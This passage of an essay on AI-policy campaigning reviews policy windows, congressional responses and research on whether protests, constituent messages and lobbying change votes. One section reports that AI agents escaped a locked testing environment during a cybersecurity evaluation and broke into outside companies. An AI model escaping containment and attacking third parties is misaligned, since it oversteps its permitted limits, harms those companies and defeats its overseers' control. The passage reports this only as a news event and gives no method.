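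Policy windows may also recur. If the same odds applied independently in each of three successive Congresses, the chance of at least one success would be about 34% without preparation and 46% with it. The second figure assumes that the preparation lasted or that somebody kept funding it. The six-point gain in each Congress comes from all the preparation combined, and one more group may add very little.

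The least realistic assumption is that the chance of a window is fixed. An incident opens a window only if people notice it and agree that it matters. If preparation also raised the chance of a window from 60% to 65%, the total would reach 20.2%. Elmore's argument is partly about this, because she thinks a potential warning shot produces only confusion by default.

### The break-in of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. In a brief investigation published in August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The incident meets most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could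 happen. But nobody died, and there was nothing to photograph comparable to the oil-soaked birds of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after the disclosure, but they had published a draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported at the time that a safety group was already criticising the draft as too weak. The bill was the part of that 269-page draft that dealt with overseeing frontier AI, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, which considered seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. Capitol Releases soon carried endorsements from organisations including Fathom, whose chief executive favoured a market of independent verifiers and had evidently been following the draft.

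In July, Obernolte gave general reasons for the bill. He said that AI was advancing rapidly, that Congress had to keep pace without undermining innovation, and that developers needed clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, he and Trahan were among ten House members from both parties who wrote to their leaders about the recent incidents, calling them "warning shots" and asking for immediate action on AI bills. Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributed the letter to the Hugging Face attack and the industry warnings that followed it, and promoted the FRONTIER Act in the same press release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The sponsors had a proposal before July and attached it to a new problem afterwards, which is the method Kingdon described.

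Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did the same with a bill they had introduced in September 2025, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In their letter asking for a vote, they wrote that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, Solender reported. Other bills are harder to classify:

| Bill | What existed before July 21 | Reasons that sponsors gave afterwards |
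|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Full text, introduced in September 2025 | Attacks by rogue agents; industry cannot evaluate itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Full draft, published June 4 | At first, rapid progress and clear rules; by September, the break-in |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The demand for a ban, but no published bill | Loss of control at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
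| MONITOR Act | The idea of licensing, but no published bill | Rogue agents and warnings from industry |
| SAFE AI Act | Some of its ideas, but no published draft | Its sponsors Beyer and Jacobs signed the September letter about the incidents |

The three most restrictive bills in the table all appeared after the break-in. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on September 3, about six weeks after the disclosure, and released it on September 23. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft followed in December. This counts against the idea that a campaign must have a finished bill ready before a window opens, since legislators evidently could produce serious drafts within a few months.

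But few of the ideas were new. The Future of Life Institute had been calling for a prohibition on superintelligence since 2025, and OpenAI had argued for licensing in 2023. By March 24, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would pause new data centres and already cited experts' warnings of catastrophe. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published on September 13, Schiff (2026) said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, and had been hearing about the existential threat for years. He described rogue agents as "harbingers" of that threat. He is the clearest example of what Elmore and MIRI have in mind, a legislator who already had a way to interpret the incident when it happened. But he may not have got it from campaigners, since many of the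 people he learned from work for AI companies in his state.

Members without that background could react too, but if they are frightened and have no strong view of their own, they may well choose the mildest measure that responds to the news. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

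### What else could explain the autumn

Other things besides the break-in changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Bullock thought the change was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Mythos had not attacked anybody, so a demonstration of what a model could do seems to have moved the administration before any accident did.

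Voters were already pressing legislators before July. On June 8, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) described a growing number of Democratic bills on AI. A week before OpenAI's disclosure, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that the push for a data centre moratorium was "going mainstream" in the party. Much of the voters' concern was about jobs and local communities, not agents escaping human control. Anyone who simply compared the number of AI bills before and after July would wrongly attribute part of an existing trend to the break-in.

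The timing in Congress is also hard to explain by the break-in alone. The busiest week came in mid-September, nearly two months after the disclosure. The summer recess explains some of the delay. But Solender linked several new bipartisan efforts to the week before that one, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears about the technology. Their warnings were advocacy, and so was *Pacing the Frontier*, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported had appeared a week after the disclosure. The incident gave these people an example to cite, and they explained it and kept it in the news, so they deserve some of the credit for what happened after July 21.

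### The politics stream

Republican leaders had a different interpretation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China, Roll Call reported in mid-September. Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on his own AI bill but did not know whether it would "get any traction". Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation thoroughly at their policy lunch that Tuesday. In Kingdon's terms, campaigners had a problem and more than enough proposals, but the politics stream had not joined them.

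On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". The House was about to leave for six weeks. By early December, Congress had still passed nothing.

Other venues acted, as Baumgartner and Jones might have expected. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But after the Chinese president's state visit that week, the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The White House also set up its SI Force under the director of national intelligence,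 as *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state can bring such a suit without a new federal law. If California wins, the judgment could restrict OpenAI more than any bill then before Congress. Campaigners can claim only limited credit for the lawsuit and the talks with China, because neither required a bill they had drafted and governments have their own reasons to worry about AI systems that attack companies.

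None of this settles the dispute about preparation. In the invented example, a window closes without a law 80% of the time if nobody has prepared and 70% of the time if somebody has. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely before July should therefore raise the probability that preparation does nothing only from 50% to about 53%. Even that would be premature, because Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. At that pace, it would pass an AI law in December 2027.

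The revised FRONTIER Act has dropped its three-year override of stronger state laws, and neither of its two main rivals contains one. This is the clearest sign of movement, and Hashim and colleagues called it a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. A similar concession ended the long argument over oil spills, but here legislators have so far made it only on paper.

The next window is predictable, because the new Congress elected in the midterms, which changed the politics stream, meets in January 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite in Congress for strict regulation but thinks the threat of a veto makes this a good opportunity for light-touch rules. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would use the weeks between the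 election and January to push through a bill of their own choosing. People other than campaigners for a pause have also prepared for the window, and Congress could pass a weak law and believe it has dealt with the problem.

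## What studies of protest movements have found

The effect of protests on elections is hard to measure because people tend to protest where support for their cause is already growing. If a sympathetic candidate later wins there, the protests may have won votes, or the same discontent may have produced both the protests and the win. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) describes an analysis of every congressional election from 1960 to 1990, in which a wave of liberal protest in a district was associated with a 2% gain for the Democratic candidate and a 6% loss for the Republican. The article presents these changes as effects of the protests, but the district may have been moving left anyway.

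Sociologists have mostly studied the effects of protest movements by collecting many cases and counting successes. More recently, economists have looked for random events, usually weather, that made some protests bigger than others. Few researchers in either field have asked how much a protest changes the chance that a particular law passes.

### Counting successes

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged the American status quo between 1800 and 1945, so that he wouldn't study only famous movements. He counted two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it represented, and it won new advantages if those people got at least part of what it had asked for. Twenty groups won both, six won only new advantages, five won only acceptance,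 and 22 won neither.

About half of the groups Gamson studied got some of what they wanted, but his measure doesn't show whether they caused those gains. Groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents did much worse than the rest. Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, reanalysed the data in 1980 and argued that, among the remaining groups, organisation and tactics made little difference and success tended to come during national crises. Gamson disputed this. Goldstone's conclusion resembles the view that a frightened government will restrict AI whatever campaigners do. It rests on real cases, but 53 groups are very few for separating the effects of tactics from those of crises.

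Edwin Amenta judges a movement's success by its collective benefits, meaning anything that helps the people it speaks for, even if it asked for something else. His best-known case is the Townsend Plan, a mass movement of the 1930s that demanded $200 a month for Americans over 60. Congress never enacted the plan, but Amenta argues that the movement made government support for the elderly more generous. By the same standard, a campaign for an AI pause would have partly succeeded if it led to a licensing law instead of the pause it wanted. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010), Amenta and three colleagues found that most studies showed the largest movements had some influence, but that researchers had not addressed how much.

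Marco Giugni's *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) compares the amount of protest by peace, environmental and antinuclear movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland with later changes in policy. Protest had little effect on its own, but it had more when a movement also had allies in government and public opinion on its side. AI campaigners now have some public support and some allies in government, though not the president.

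For *Artists of the Possible* (2014), Matt Grossmann read 268 histories of American domestic policy since 1945 and recorded whom the historians credited for some 790 important decisions. The historians credited interest groups with a part in about half of these decisions, but mentioned lobbying and general support much more often than protest. This is useful evidence about who tends to be involved when policy changes. But policy historians write mainly about changes that happened, and they may credit whoever was most visible at the time.

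The same bias affects research on protest. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Protests*, compared 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries with those that economists and political scientists had studied. Researchers had disproportionately studied large, successful protests, and the United States was among the most over-represented countries.

This can badly mislead readers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 campaigns succeed, and that scholars write about 40 of the successes and 40 of the 950 failures. Half of the campaigns studied will have succeeded, although the true rate is 5%. Anyone who looks only at the successes for tips will also learn that nearly all of them held marches, but not that nearly all the failed campaigns did too.

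### Rain on the day of a rally

Researchers can use rain as a natural experiment to test whether protests affect votes, because rain keeps some people at home and doesn't depend on anyone's politics. They compare places that usually have the same chance of rain on the date of a protest, but where it rained in some and stayed dry in others. If the dry places later vote differently from the wet ones, the protest probably contributed to the difference.

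Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance then gives an estimate of votes per protester. This step also assumes that rain changed later votes only by changing the size of the crowd, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Rain could also make the rally less inspiring for those who came, or lead a newspaper not to send a photographer. In that case the rally still mattered, but the calculation overestimates the effect of each additional protester.

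Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined its rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less, adjusting for each county's usual chance of rain, population and past votes. On average 0.16% of a county's population protested, and rain lowered that share by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. The differences lasted well over a year:

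| Outcome | Where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | About 13% more |
| Turnout at the 2010 rallies | About twice as high |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points higher |
| Share of the population voting Republican in the 2010 House elections | 1.04 percentage points higher |
| Share of the population voting Democratic | No clear difference |
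| Democratic House members retiring before the election | About 9 percentage points more likely |
| House members' votes on bills in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with a margin of error from about four to 21. Madestam and colleagues also estimated that the rallies brought Republicans 3.2–5.8 million votes nationwide, or only about seven per protester, so the paper's own estimates differ. The paper's method also gives larger effects than a simple comparison of counties by crowd size, which is odd because simple comparisons are usually suspected of exaggerating effects. Madestam and colleagues suggest that inaccurate crowd counts lower the simple comparison's estimate, or that the people whom rain keeps at home are moderates with more persuadable friends.

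The researchers checked the results in several ways. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict votes in 2008, before the Tea Party existed, as it would have if the wet counties had simply been less Republican. The researchers also repeated the analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. Only 1% of those days gave a larger apparent effect on the 2009 crowds, but about 9% gave a larger apparent effect, in either direction, on Republican votes. For all the outcomes combined, the figure was 2.9%. The evidence that the rallies had some effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of votes.

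The Tea Party results are also hard to explain with Lohmann's theory that crowds matter because they reveal what people privately believe. A crowd that is small because of rain reveals little about opinion. Any false impression it gave legislators should have faded as they learned more about their districts, but the effect on their votes did not fade. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered largely because people met there and went on to form local groups. If so, a campaign gains more from getting marchers to meet again than from making the march look impressive.

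### Earth Day and its long-term effects

Between 20 and 25 million Americans, roughly one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970. They picked up litter, planted trees, attended teach-ins and marched. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) asked whether a place's weather that day predicted anything about that place one or two decades later.

Among people who were under 20 on the first Earth Day in 1970, those from places with more rain than usual that day were more opposed to environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. The effect was modest, and each extra millimetre of rain made about as much difference as being a year older. For all ages together, the effect disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for local characteristics such as income and education. Earth Day may have influenced mainly the young, or adults may have followed it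 on television, where local rain made no difference.

Hungerman and Moorthy also found more carbon monoxide in the air, and more babies with birth defects in the 1980s, in places where it had rained more on Earth Day. Ten millimetres of extra rain that day was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in birth defects, from a base of about 1%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one day's rain, but when they repeated the test with rainfall from about 500 other April days, only 1.2% of those days predicted birth defects as strongly. The carbon monoxide result was weaker, with 8% of the other days predicting carbon monoxide as strongly, and they found no consistent effect on birth weight.

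The evidence on attendance is the weakest part of the study. Nobody counted Earth Day crowds county by county, so Hungerman and Moorthy relied partly on a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 said they had joined a demonstration in 1970. Most of their estimates suggest that rain reduced participation, but the results depend on the method. A later survey of volunteering on more recent Earth Days also suggests that rain reduces participation. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it isn't enough to calculate an effect per participant.

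Many accounts also credit Earth Day with helping to bring about the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Comparing counties, whether by rainfall or anything else, can't test that claim, because a federal law applies to all of them at once. A protest could therefore change national policy a great deal and show no effect in these comparisons. It could also win votes in hundreds of counties without changing what Congress does.

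### The Women's March and Black Lives Matter

Some three million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, concluded that it raised turnout in the 2018 House elections and won votes for women and candidates from ethnic minorities. Rain alone did not predict attendance, so they had a computer select the combination of weather conditions that did. By their estimate, if another 1% of a county's population marched, the vote share of these candidates rose by about 12.7 percentage points. (The text of the paper gives 12.95.)

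Letting a computer choose the weather measures is defensible because it selects them by how well they predict march attendance, not votes. But with many candidate measures, some will predict attendance by luck, and the reader has to trust more steps. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* instead compares places by their distance from a march. More conservative women ran in Republican primaries near the protests, but this did not lead to election wins. Democratic women won more seats regardless of distance. That could mean the march had no local effect on them, or that it encouraged women everywhere, including those who watched it on the news.

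A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests shows how rainfall studies can go wrong. In *Weather to Protest*, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios estimated that another 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of its presidential vote by 3.3 percentage points. But when they tried rainfall from nine other periods, six gave statistically significant results. Rain in the fortnight beginning April 29, almost a month before the killing of George Floyd set off the protests, seemed to matter nearly as much as rain during them. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested that the earlier rain may have stood in for the later rain, because a wet April often precedes a wet June. That is possible, but wet and dry counties may also have differed in some way unrelated to protest, and their data can't rule this out.

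### Peaceful and violent protest

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near peaceful protests. Newspapers tended to cover peaceful marches as stories about civil rights, especially when the police attacked the marchers, and violent protests as stories about crime and disorder. Wasow also studied the riots that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Because rain discourages rioting, he used differences in rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence, and found that it moved white voters 1.5–7.9% towards the Republicans. He thought this was probably enough to elect Richard Nixon that November.

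The two findings are often quoted together, but the one about violent protests is stronger because only that estimate uses rainfall. For peaceful protests, Wasow compared otherwise similar counties, and protesters may have chosen places that were already becoming more Democratic.

Other evidence on violence is mixed. In laboratory experiments that Orazani and colleagues reviewed in 2021, people who read about nonviolent protests became more sympathetic to the cause. But reading an article in a laboratory is very different from voting, and the published studies reported larger effects than the dissertations and conference papers. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose in the Los Angeles area after the 1992 riot, among white as well as Black voters. In Gamson's sample, too,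 groups that used violence won new advantages more often than average. But Gamson suspected that groups turned to violence when they were already confident of winning, so the violence may not have caused their success.

The evidence suggests that riots can lose a movement votes in a national election, as they probably did in 1968. It doesn't show that violence always backfires, and one movement's experience in an extraordinary year isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

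### Objections to the rainfall method

Rain affects many things besides protests. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (2024), the political scientist Jonathan Mellon listed 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction in studies that rely on weather. The economist Heather Sarsons gave an earlier example in *Rainfall and Conflict* (2015). Researchers had used rain to study how farm incomes affect riots in India, assuming that dry years make farmers poorer. Sarsons found that rain predicted riots just as well in districts where dams protected farmers' incomes from drought, so rain must have been affecting riots in some other way.

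Placebo tests, like the one Madestam and colleagues ran on 627 other April days, resolve much of this objection. If rain affected votes through farm incomes or people's moods, it should do so on ordinary days too, and for the Tea Party and Earth Day it mostly did not. The tests cannot rule out a side effect that occurs only on the day of a protest, such as reduced press coverage. Madestam and colleagues accept this, but point out that their comparison of wet and dry places would still show that the rallies mattered.

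Rain also tends to fall on neighbouring counties together, so 2,758 counties provide much less information than 2,758 independent observations would. In 2017 the political scientist Alicia Cooperman reanalysed research on rain and election turnout using historical weather patterns, and found much more uncertainty than the usual statistics had implied. Placebo dates help with this problem too, because rain on other days falls in similar regional patches. The 9% figure for Republican votes therefore deserves more attention than the paper's more impressive conventional statistics.

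### Two reviews and their critics

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, reviewed these five natural experiments and was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. Pooling the results, he estimated that a cause gains about 12 percentage points of the vote for each additional 1% of the population that protests, with a standard error of 4 points. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

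That figure rests on only two studies, those of the Tea Party and the Women's March. Dickens left out Black Lives Matter because it had failed its placebo tests, and including it would have lowered the estimate to about eight. The Earth Day and civil rights papers didn't report comparable numbers. The two that remain also measure different things, since one counts votes for a party and the other counts votes for certain kinds of candidate in either party. (Dickens gives the Tea Party outcome as the 2012 election, but Madestam and colleagues studied the 2010 midterms. The slip does not affect his arithmetic.)

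He also tested how much the result depended on unpublished failures by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to about 6.4 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. This test is deliberately harsh, but it shows how little evidence there is. The 90% credence is easier to defend than the 12-point estimate because it requires only that protests sometimes work, and it draws on all the studies together.

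James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a broader review in 2022. They had strong confidence that protests can have significant short-term effects, and medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%. They had low confidence that protests can influence policy, because the evidence was mixed, and they found little evidence about policymakers' beliefs. Dickens thought they had overstated some individual studies but reached sound general conclusions.

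A commenter on the review was much harsher. Özden and Glover had based their confidence in each claim on how many sound studies supported it, with seven or more counting as strong. The commenter pointed out that a thousand studies of something useless would produce about 50 positive results by chance. Özden replied that they had looked for studies on both sides, and that all five sound studies on voting had found a positive effect in at least some settings, which was very unlikely to be luck. He is probably right that luck alone doesn't explain the results, since five false positives would take about a hundred studies at the usual threshold for statistical significance. But researchers who try several analyses of the same data can get false positives from fewer studies, and journals are more willing to publish studies that find a protest worked.

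The commenter also objected that Özden and Glover had partly selected their cases by outcome, because they set out to study unusually influential movements. Özden replied that they had not excluded any study for finding no effect, and that they wanted to know what protests can achieve rather than what is typical. He added that there was almost no research on small protests, although most protests are small. This is a reasonable defense of the review, but it means that a small group can't use the review's figures to predict the effect of its own protests.

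### What carries over to AI

The most relevant finding for AI campaigners may be that Tea Party rallies brought out more Republican voters without noticeably reducing the Democratic vote, which suggests that they mobilised people who were already sympathetic. AI campaigners have a similar opportunity, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast but few seem to base their vote on it. A protest that turned some of them into organisers could make AI a more prominent issue even if it persuaded nobody.

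But the Tea Party could turn enthusiasm into votes because its supporters could vote Republican. Neither major party campaigns for a pause in AI development, and people in both are concerned about AI. Voters motivated by an AI rally may find that neither candidate in their district has a position on the issue, or that both have the same one.

Even the Tea Party's votes did not quickly change policy. President Obama's health insurance law, one of its main targets, passed in March 2010, less than a year after the rallies. The movement had its greatest success that November, when Republicans won the House and could block further bills. A new law to restrict AI would need approval at every stage, so its opponents could stop it by blocking one, as the Tea Party did. A study that finds a protest movement gained votes may therefore be better evidence that the movement can prevent laws than that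 it can pass them.

The movements in these studies were also far larger than PauseAI, whose biggest protest drew about 300 people. The average Tea Party rally drew only 815, but more than 500 rallies took place on the same day. By Dickens's pooled estimate, shifting the American vote by one percentage point would take about 285,000 protesters, and by his more cautious estimate, about 530,000. If PauseAI's 300 marchers in London had each shifted 12 votes, as in the Tea Party study, they would have shifted 3,600 in total, or about one in 8,000 of the votes cast in the 2024 British general election.

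The effect per protester may also vary with the size of the protest. The 2009 rallies and the Women's March each launched a movement, and many attendees had never met before. A campaign's tenth protest, attended mostly by people who came to the ninth, could easily achieve less per person. In a threshold model, it could also achieve far more if the crowd was just large enough to draw in others. The studies of votes cited here all concern causes that already had millions of supporters willing to march, so they can't show which outcome is more likely for a group of 300.

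A protest that small is unlikely to change an election by itself, but it may get a journalist to write about the issue or a legislator to agree to a meeting. Experiments on how legislators respond to being contacted are better evidence of those effects than vote counts are.

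## How constituents and lobbyists affect legislators

Da Rui and Fournes describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who does not act on an expert's warning about AI because her constituents write to her about other things. If public opinion has little influence on policy, letters about AI would not persuade her to act either. Researchers have studied that influence by comparing polls with the laws that followed and by running experiments on legislators.

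### Whether policy follows opinion

In a 2003 review of 30 studies, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and elites. But those studies could cover only issues that pollsters had asked about, which are mostly issues people already care about. *Democracy's Denominator* (2016) started instead from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy.

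Pollsters now often ask about AI in general, but they rarely ask about the clauses that would make an AI law restrictive, such as those that set who may block a model and on what evidence. Legislators who want to follow public opinion on these clauses therefore have very little polling to guide them.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, however, found in a 2014 article that average citizens seemed to have almost no influence of their own on policy, once they accounted for the views of affluent citizens and organised interests. Gilens had collected polls on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each became law within four years. Even proposals that 80% of the public favoured passed only about 43% of the time. If they are right, AI campaigners are more likely to change policy by persuading affluent citizens and organised interests than by persuading the general public.

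Critics have since weakened this result considerably. The affluent citizens in the data are those at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000. Their views are very close to those of middle-income people. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) found that on the minority of proposals where the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) pointed out that Gilens and Page made a causal claim, and it is hard to tell which of two groups caused a policy when both wanted it.

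Gilens tried to solve this problem by studying only proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step created the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proposals the affluent like more than the poor do pass 30% of the time when 20% of the poor support them and 40% of the time when 50% do. Proposals the affluent like less pass 20% of the time when 50% of the poor support them and 30% of the time when 80% do. In both sets of proposals, those with more support among the poor pass more often. But a line fitted to all four points is flat, so the poor appear to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

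Enns found that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for business and mass-membership groups. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026), Gelman asked him how much this changed the political conclusion, since a proposal is still more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than the poor do. Enns replied that something else must explain that pattern, because legislators have no data on the gap between income groups and so couldn't be tracking it. Both agreed that nothing can be learned about the very rich from the data. That is a serious gap for AI policy, where the opponents of restriction include some of the world's richest people and companies.

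Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with what their districts wanted. The legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, somewhat more than the 50% expected by chance. Their votes depended mainly on their own ideology, and he found no reliable evidence that competitive elections, term limits or media attention made them vote with their district more often. This suggests that voters influence policy mostly by choosing whom to elect, so a campaign that pressures sitting legislators may achieve less than one that helps to replace them.

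### Messages from constituents

Field experiments can show whether hearing from constituents changes how legislators vote, because researchers choose at random which legislators are contacted. Comparing votes with polls can't show this. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran an early experiment in New Hampshire, where constituents emailed some legislators in support of bills for smoke-free workplaces. He estimated that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The legislators received an average of about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few emails, though a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may not get many emails.

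In 2011 Bergan and Rick Cole worked with a coalition that wanted Michigan to require anti-bullying policies in its schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and offered to put those who agreed straight through to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 such calls, or none. Those assigned to receive calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with the number of calls, the legislator's party, or how competitive the district was.

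The anti-bullying bill passed easily, so the calls probably added votes it did not need. Bergan also warned that few people were following the issue and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expected smaller effects on more prominent and divisive subjects. AI regulation is now much more prominent than school bullying was in Michigan, but the parties have not yet settled their positions on it, so more members may be open to persuasion than on abortion or guns.

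Constituents' messages may work by correcting what legislators believe about their districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this by surveying 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session. They gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and those members were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished.

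But it is hard to get legislators to look at such data. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. The results may differ because the New Mexicans were answering questions about proposals that legislators were about to vote on. A general poll on AI risk, sent when no vote is approaching, looks more like the dashboard.

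### Getting people to write

A campaign first has to persuade its supporters to contact their legislators, and they may be tired of being asked when an issue is in the news every day. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, studied this during the Brexit dispute in July 2019. People's Vote, a campaign for a second referendum, had 119,362 supporters whose members of Parliament (MPs) had not backed one. It emailed a random four-fifths of them, asking them to write to their MP through its website. About 3.4% of those emailed did so within three days, compared with 0.1% of those who received no email.

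The emails produced about 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, an average of fewer than ten each. Traffic on Britain's most popular independent site for contacting MPs did not fall, so most of these messages were probably new. Telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them, or that time was short, made no difference on average to whether they wrote, though past donors were more likely to write if told that their MP disagreed.

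Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues measured whether supporters wrote to MPs but did not measure how MPs voted. Parliament had rejected a second referendum by 12 votes that April, and the campaign believed it needed seven more MPs, but it never got its referendum. Ten more emails may have little effect on an MP who has already received hundreds on the subject and whose party has told her how to vote.

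The emails also gave MPs a misleading picture, because supporters were more likely to respond if they lived in places that had voted heavily for Brexit. An MP there could have concluded that her constituents were changing their minds when only the minority had become more vocal. That may help a campaign, but only until the majority writes in too.

Page and Ruebeck (2023), in *Reaching across the aisle*, asked Democrats to email Congress about climate change and told some of them that doing so would send invitations to up to ten other people. Telling them this raised the share who emailed by 16 percentage points, an increase of about half. The invitations themselves raised the rate of emailing by 5.8 points among liberals but only 2.1 points among conservatives. A movement that grows by invitation may therefore send most of its messages to legislators who already agree with it.

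### Donors and lobbyists

Meeting a legislator is harder than emailing one, and campaign donations help people get meetings. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet about a dozen of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails called the members either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors", chosen at random.

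A member of Congress or chief of staff came to the meeting in 12.5% of cases (8 of 64 offices) when the office knew that the visitors were donors, and in 2.4% (3 of 127) when it did not. With so few cases the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. About half of the offices in each group offered a meeting with somebody. The experiment is not evidence that donors change votes, because only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

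Meeting a legislator may not be enough either. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no sign that the lobbyists' expertise won any support:

| Bills and year | Measure of support | Lobbied | Not lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Cosponsoring the bill | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| College funding, 2016 | Tweeting in favour | 1.4% | 2.9% |
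| College funding, 2017 | Tweeting in favour | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | Tweeting in favour | 0% | 0% |

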